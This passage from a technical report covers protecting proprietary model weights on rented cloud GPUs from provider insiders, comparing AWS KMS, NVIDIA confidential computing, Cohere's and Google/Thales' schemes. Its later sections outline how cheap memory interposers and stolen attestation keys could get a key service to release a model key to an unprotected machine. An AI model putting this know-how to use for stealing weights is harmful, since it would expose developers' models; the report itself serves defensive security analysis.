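The proxy can still apply its own rules, such as limits on the time and number of unwraps. These rules also help if AWS Support resets the policy in AWS KMS, because AWS Support can't change the rules in the customer's proxy.

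| Insider | Attested release through AWS KMS | Effect of adding an external key store |
|---|---|---|
| Storage insider | Gets encrypted weights and wrapped data keys | A partner in AWS KMS also needs the customer's key manager to answer |
| Host administrator | Might reach the weights if AWS's isolation failed | None |
| Key-service operator | Might bypass the attestation check by altering the hosts' software | Gets no new unwraps while the proxy is off, and risks a refusal or a suspicious log entry while it's on |
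| Support or service engineer | Can't get the data keys by acting as EBS or S3, but might misuse a policy reset | A reset doesn't get past the proxy's own rules |
| Data-centre technician | Might tap the GPU server | None for the running model |

The combination therefore helps mainly against the key-service operator and the support engineer, and it requires the developer to accept the outages and running costs of an external key store.

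A developer could instead have its own key service check the attestation document, so that no AWS KMS operator would have a part in releasing the key. AWS allows this, but customers have to build the software that receives and validates the documents. The developer would still rely on AWS's signature as evidence that the approved code was running, and on AWS's hypervisor to keep the weights private afterwards.

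## Model keys released to confidential GPU machines by an outside key service

Nitro Enclaves can keep a developer's own staff away from the weights, but AWS signs the evidence about the machine, and AWS KMS usually checks it. To keep AWS's staff out as well, the developer needs evidence signed by another company and a key service that AWS doesn't run. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make processors that sign evidence with keys rooted in the chip. A key service outside the cloud can check those signatures and send the model's key directly to the machine.

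NVIDIA describes how to do this in a 2026 reference architecture, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. The design is for AI companies that want to run a model on a customer's premises or in a customer's cloud account without letting the customer copy the weights. A developer who rents GPUs can use the same design. The cloud provider is then what NVIDIA calls the platform operator, which starts the machine but never receives the model key. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

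### From encrypted weights to a running model

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching confidential mode.

Suppose the developer rents a machine with eight B300 GPUs for the 1.4-terabyte model. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, observed 267 GiB of memory on each B300, so eight hold about 2,290 gigabytes. That leaves plenty of room for the data of ongoing conversations. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence:

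1. The developer builds and signs a machine image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy for releasing the model key. The key and the policy go into a key service.
2. The cloud provider sets up the host, assigns the GPUs, puts them in confidential mode, and starts the developer's image as a confidential virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one use. Software in the machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs, along with measurements of the image, all tied to that nonce.
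4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and a list of expected values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates, among other things.
5. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the model key into the machine over a secure channel.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

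The nonce prevents anyone from replaying old evidence, whereas a Nitro attestation document works for up to five minutes. The evidence also covers the GPUs, which AWS's attestation doesn't appear to do. Each GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, so the verifier can check that the GPU is genuine and in full confidential mode. The host chooses the mode, so a host administrator could put the GPU in a debugging mode that exposes its performance counters, but NVIDIA (2025) says that attestation then fails.

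NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends an image that contains little besides the serving software and the attestation client and has remote login turned off. As with a Nitro enclave, someone has to approve each new version of the software before it can receive the key.

Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so the developer can refuse the next release but can't take back a key the machine already has.

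### Tying the key to the right machine

In its sequence, NVIDIA doesn't explain how the secure channel in step 5 works. The details matter because an insider might pass along genuine evidence from a protected machine and have the key sent to a different one.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) presents a system that prevents this. It protects an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. The adapter's owner runs the check instead of relying on the cloud provider. The evidence covers the public key of the machine's encrypted connection, so the owner knows that the connection ends inside the machine that produced the evidence. In tests on real TDX hardware, the system withheld its secrets from machines with altered software or startup settings. The protected service, which used no GPU, took about 0.9 percent longer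 than running the same model directly in the same confidential machine.

The researchers' strict policy required Intel's evidence to show an up-to-date platform, but the cloud platform they used reported "OutOfDate", so they changed the policy to accept that status. A developer who rents machines can't install the provider's firmware updates, and may face the same choice between leaving the model off until the provider updates and sending the key to a machine that may have known flaws.

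### Who runs the verifier and the key service

To exclude the cloud provider's insiders, the developer or an independent company has to run both the verifier and the key service. An insider who controlled the key service could take the model key directly. Anyone who controlled the verifier, or could edit the policy or the expected values, could get an unprotected machine approved, and the key service would send the key there.

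NVIDIA puts the keys in an "on-prem KMS" but doesn't specify whose premises it means. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, whoever deploys the system records whether the key service runs inside or outside the cluster. A key service inside a rented cluster would run on the provider's machines, where a host administrator might be able to read its memory. To withhold the keys from the provider's insiders, the key service has to run outside the cluster, or at least in a TEE that the developer has verified independently.

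In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, Fortanix supplies both parts, as a hosted service or as software for the customer's premises. NVIDIA says the model's owner should control the policy for the model key. A developer who chooses the hosted version has to trust Fortanix's administrators instead of the cloud provider's. It also matters which cloud hosts the Fortanix service, because if the same provider hosts the GPU machines, its insiders could have another route to the key.

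The developer can run this key service more easily than an external key store because it has to handle only one request each time a machine starts. An outage at the developer's office would still prevent new machines from starting.

### How the GPU protects the weights

A GPU can't read the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the driver inside the machine encrypts each block of weights with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in an ordinary memory buffer. The GPU copies the block from there and decrypts it. A technician who taps the PCIe link gets ciphertext, which makes the kind of attack described in *Hermes Attack* much harder.

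The main protection inside the GPU is a firewall. At startup, the firmware clears the GPU's memory and sets up the firewall before it enables the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that confidential mode closes the GPU's debugging port and limits remote-management tools to basic health information. These measures should stop a host administrator from reading the weights with ordinary tools, even if the weights aren't encrypted in GPU memory.

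The H100 computes on plaintext data in HBM, the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's post on the chip explains that HBM is "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". Descriptions of confidential computing often overstate how well data in GPU memory is protected. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted the entire time they are in GPU memory, which is the opposite of what NVIDIA says about the H100.

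The protection differs between GPUs:

| GPU | The GPU's own memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | Firewalled, not encrypted | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell generation) | Firewalled, probably not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell generation) | Traffic to the memory chips is encrypted | Encrypted | No NVLink connection |

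The entry for the B200 and B300 is uncertain because the sources disagree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell-generation chips encrypt their HBM, but its researchers couldn't test this because no cloud provider yet offered the chips in confidential mode. Yin and Wang say that the B300 protects its HBM with a firewall and doesn't encrypt it, but the source they cite, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), is a study of the H100. Yin and Wang's own tests fit either account, because fast encryption hardware might slow the memory only slightly.

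NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory, but don't state this for the B200. Its white paper from the same month presents encrypted links between GPUs as a Blackwell improvement but doesn't claim the same for HBM, although one sentence mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories". On balance, a developer should assume that weights in the memory of a B200 or B300 are in plaintext. The difference is plausible because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are separate from the processor and therefore easier to tap than HBM, which is in the same package as the GPU.

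NVIDIA's next generation extends the protection to a whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that data is encrypted in transit on every bus in the Vera Rubin NVL72. That doesn't establish whether data held in the HBM is also encrypted.

A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This traffic is mostly intermediate results, which could reveal something about prompts and weights. On Hopper machines it is in plaintext. On the B300, the provider's host runs the software that directs NVLink traffic, and Yin and Wang found that a customer can't verify that software or its routing tables through attestation. Encryption on the B300 should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but the customer has no direct evidence of where it goes.

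### Measured costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. In Yin and Wang's tests, a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, so its size depends heavily on the software.

| Source | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0 to 7.5 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1 to 3 percent with tuned software, 30 to 40 percent with some standard set-ups |
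| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13 to 27 percent before fixes |

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds each time the processor submitted work to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Combining the submissions into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Training models on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower in confidential mode, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data.

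Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the loss in one workload by changing a single scheduling setting. An improved loader also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4. These fixes explain much of the difference between the studies and suggest that the smaller losses are achievable.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but its 14 throughput results show an average loss of 3.9 percent, which is still modest. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and the other two teams work for confidential-computing companies, so a developer should test its own model before relying on any of these figures.

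A developer with 2,000 machines would need about 62 more to make up a 3 percent loss and about 740 more to make up a 27 percent loss.

Loading the weights also takes longer. On the B300, the transfer rate to one GPU fell from about 55 gigabytes a second to 11. At those rates, eight GPUs each loading an eighth of the 1.4-terabyte model would take about 16 seconds instead of 3, which hardly matters for a model that starts once a day.

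In an earlier, less encouraging study, *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found that moving data could take up to 19.7 times as long under confidential computing, and that encryption was limited to 3.36 gigabytes a second.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

The AI company Cohere uses confidential GPU machines to protect its customers' prompts rather than its own model weights. Its Model Vault Encrypted service, now in beta, runs a Cohere model in a confidential virtual machine that is meant to be unreadable to staff at both Cohere and the cloud provider.

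This machine generates its own key pair instead of receiving a key from an outside service. It keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. A proxy program on the customer's side confirms that the evidence has passed verification, then encrypts each prompt to that public key. With OpenAI's customer-held keys, by contrast, a new prompt reaches OpenAI's servers in readable form.

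Verification doesn't rely on the cloud provider's claims, and who performs it depends on the processor. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer's proxy checks the evidence from AMD machines itself, using NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU. For Intel machines, an Intel service called Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the proxy validates.

Cohere writes the software that runs inside the machine, and that software handles prompts in plaintext. A customer who distrusts Cohere therefore needs to know what the approved code does. Cohere says the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. Few customers will do this themselves, but one competent outsider could do it for all of them. Some of the firmware beneath the code is closed source. Cohere and the cloud provider can still see which model a customer uses,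 when requests arrive and how large they are.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need "deep physical access," such as probing the inside of a chip, as a remaining risk. This understates the risk, because researchers have broken the same processor protections with much simpler equipment.

### Google's external keys and Thales

Google and Thales offer a version called Ubiquitous Data Encryption, in which the customer's external key manager releases data keys only to attested machines. With Google's ordinary external keys, a Google storage or disk service receives the unwrapped data key. In this version, the data key travels encrypted between the key manager and the customer's own software in a Google Confidential VM (virtual machine).

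The developer would encrypt the 1.4-terabyte model's weights on its own premises, have the Thales key manager wrap the data keys, and upload the files to Google Cloud Storage. The key manager would unwrap the data keys only for a verified Confidential VM. Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* explains that the developer can also limit access to particular machines, projects and zones. A Google engineer acting as the storage service would get nothing useful, even if the request carried an approved reason code.

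The settings need care, because the product can also unwrap keys for ordinary machines. Thales calls the evidence independently verifiable, but a developer should check whether the processor's manufacturer or Google signs it. If Google's software signs it, the developer is trusting Google again, much as a Nitro customer trusts AWS.

Thales describes checks on the virtual machine and doesn't mention evidence from a GPU. The model is also too large for NVIDIA's single-GPU confidential mode, which allows only one GPU per virtual machine. In September 2025, Google offered confidential mode on H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would need at least 18 of them. The arrangement therefore suits a small model, or data that the CPU handles alone, better than this model.

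### Attacks through the memory modules

In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access could cheaply defeat these processor protections using interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's processor and its memory modules.

De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025) built one for about $50 in *Battering RAM*. Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) used another in *WireTap*, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to newer memory in *TEE.fail*. The last two teams each put the cost of their equipment at around $1,000 or less.

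| Attack | Memory type | Protection attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory on Intel, and defeated attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Recovered a key that signs attestation evidence |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Recovered Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from software on an AMD machine |

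These attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. To protect large memories quickly, the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. It also can't reliably detect when someone has replaced the data with an old copy. Stronger methods are slower and harder to apply to terabytes of memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues concluded that a software update can't solve the problem and that manufacturers would have to redesign the encryption.

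Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory, because the thief can sign false evidence for other machines. Chuang and colleagues also used stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection, so that an unprotected AI workload could appear protected. In principle, an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and give the key to a host administrator at the cloud provider. The administrator might then use it to get the developer's key service to send the model key to an unprotected machine. The provider's guards and cameras wouldn't help, because nobody would have to attach anything to a server in the data centre.

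A developer can make this harder by accepting evidence only from a list of specific processors known to be in the provider's data centres. But the provider would normally supply the list, and an insider might be able to add to it.

Intel says its products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, which is also its position on the SGX enclaves in Azure Managed HSM, and AMD gave the same reply. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves the customer relying on the provider's physical security when the provider's own staff are the people this customer wants to exclude.

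NVIDIA's documents have been less consistent. Its August 2025 white paper set the goal that interposers on PCIe links and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". PCIe encryption supports the first part of that goal. The DDR part depends on Intel and AMD, and *TEE.fail* showed two months later that it was not met. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the 2026 architecture, says the design does not protect against physical attacks and makes no exception for simple ones.

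The same list includes side channels, flaws in the serving software, and a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. An interposer attack can have much the same effect as a compromised administrator, because forged evidence makes an uncompromised key service release the key to the wrong machine.

None of the three attacks reads HBM, which is inside the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues write that opening the package to probe the memory would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A technician would find it easier to extract the model key or the attestation key from the processor's memory, then decrypt a stolen copy of the weights elsewhere.

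### The five insiders when the key service is outside

The storage insider can copy the encrypted weights, but no service at the cloud provider can unwrap the model key. The provider's key-service operator plays no part in releasing the key. Someone at the developer or at a company such as Fortanix now runs the key service, and could misuse that role in the same ways the provider's operator could.

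A support or service engineer who acts as the storage service gets only ciphertext. The engineer may be able to start the developer's image on another machine, but that machine would receive the key only if it passed attestation, and it would then be running the developer's approved software. The engineer could still shut the model down, because confidential computing doesn't prevent the provider from withholding service.

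This arrangement restricts the host administrator more than any other that lets the model run on rented GPUs. The processor and the GPUs block the administrator's usual ways of reading memory, and companies other than the cloud provider vouch for this hardware. To get the weights, the administrator would need a flaw in the approved image or the firmware, a side channel, or a stolen attestation key.

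The data-centre technician has the best remaining route. On a Hopper machine, the technician could try to tap the unencrypted links between GPUs. On either generation, the technician might get the model key by installing an interposer on the processor's memory. This would require about $1,000 in parts, a way to install the interposer unnoticed, and help from someone who controlled the host's software.
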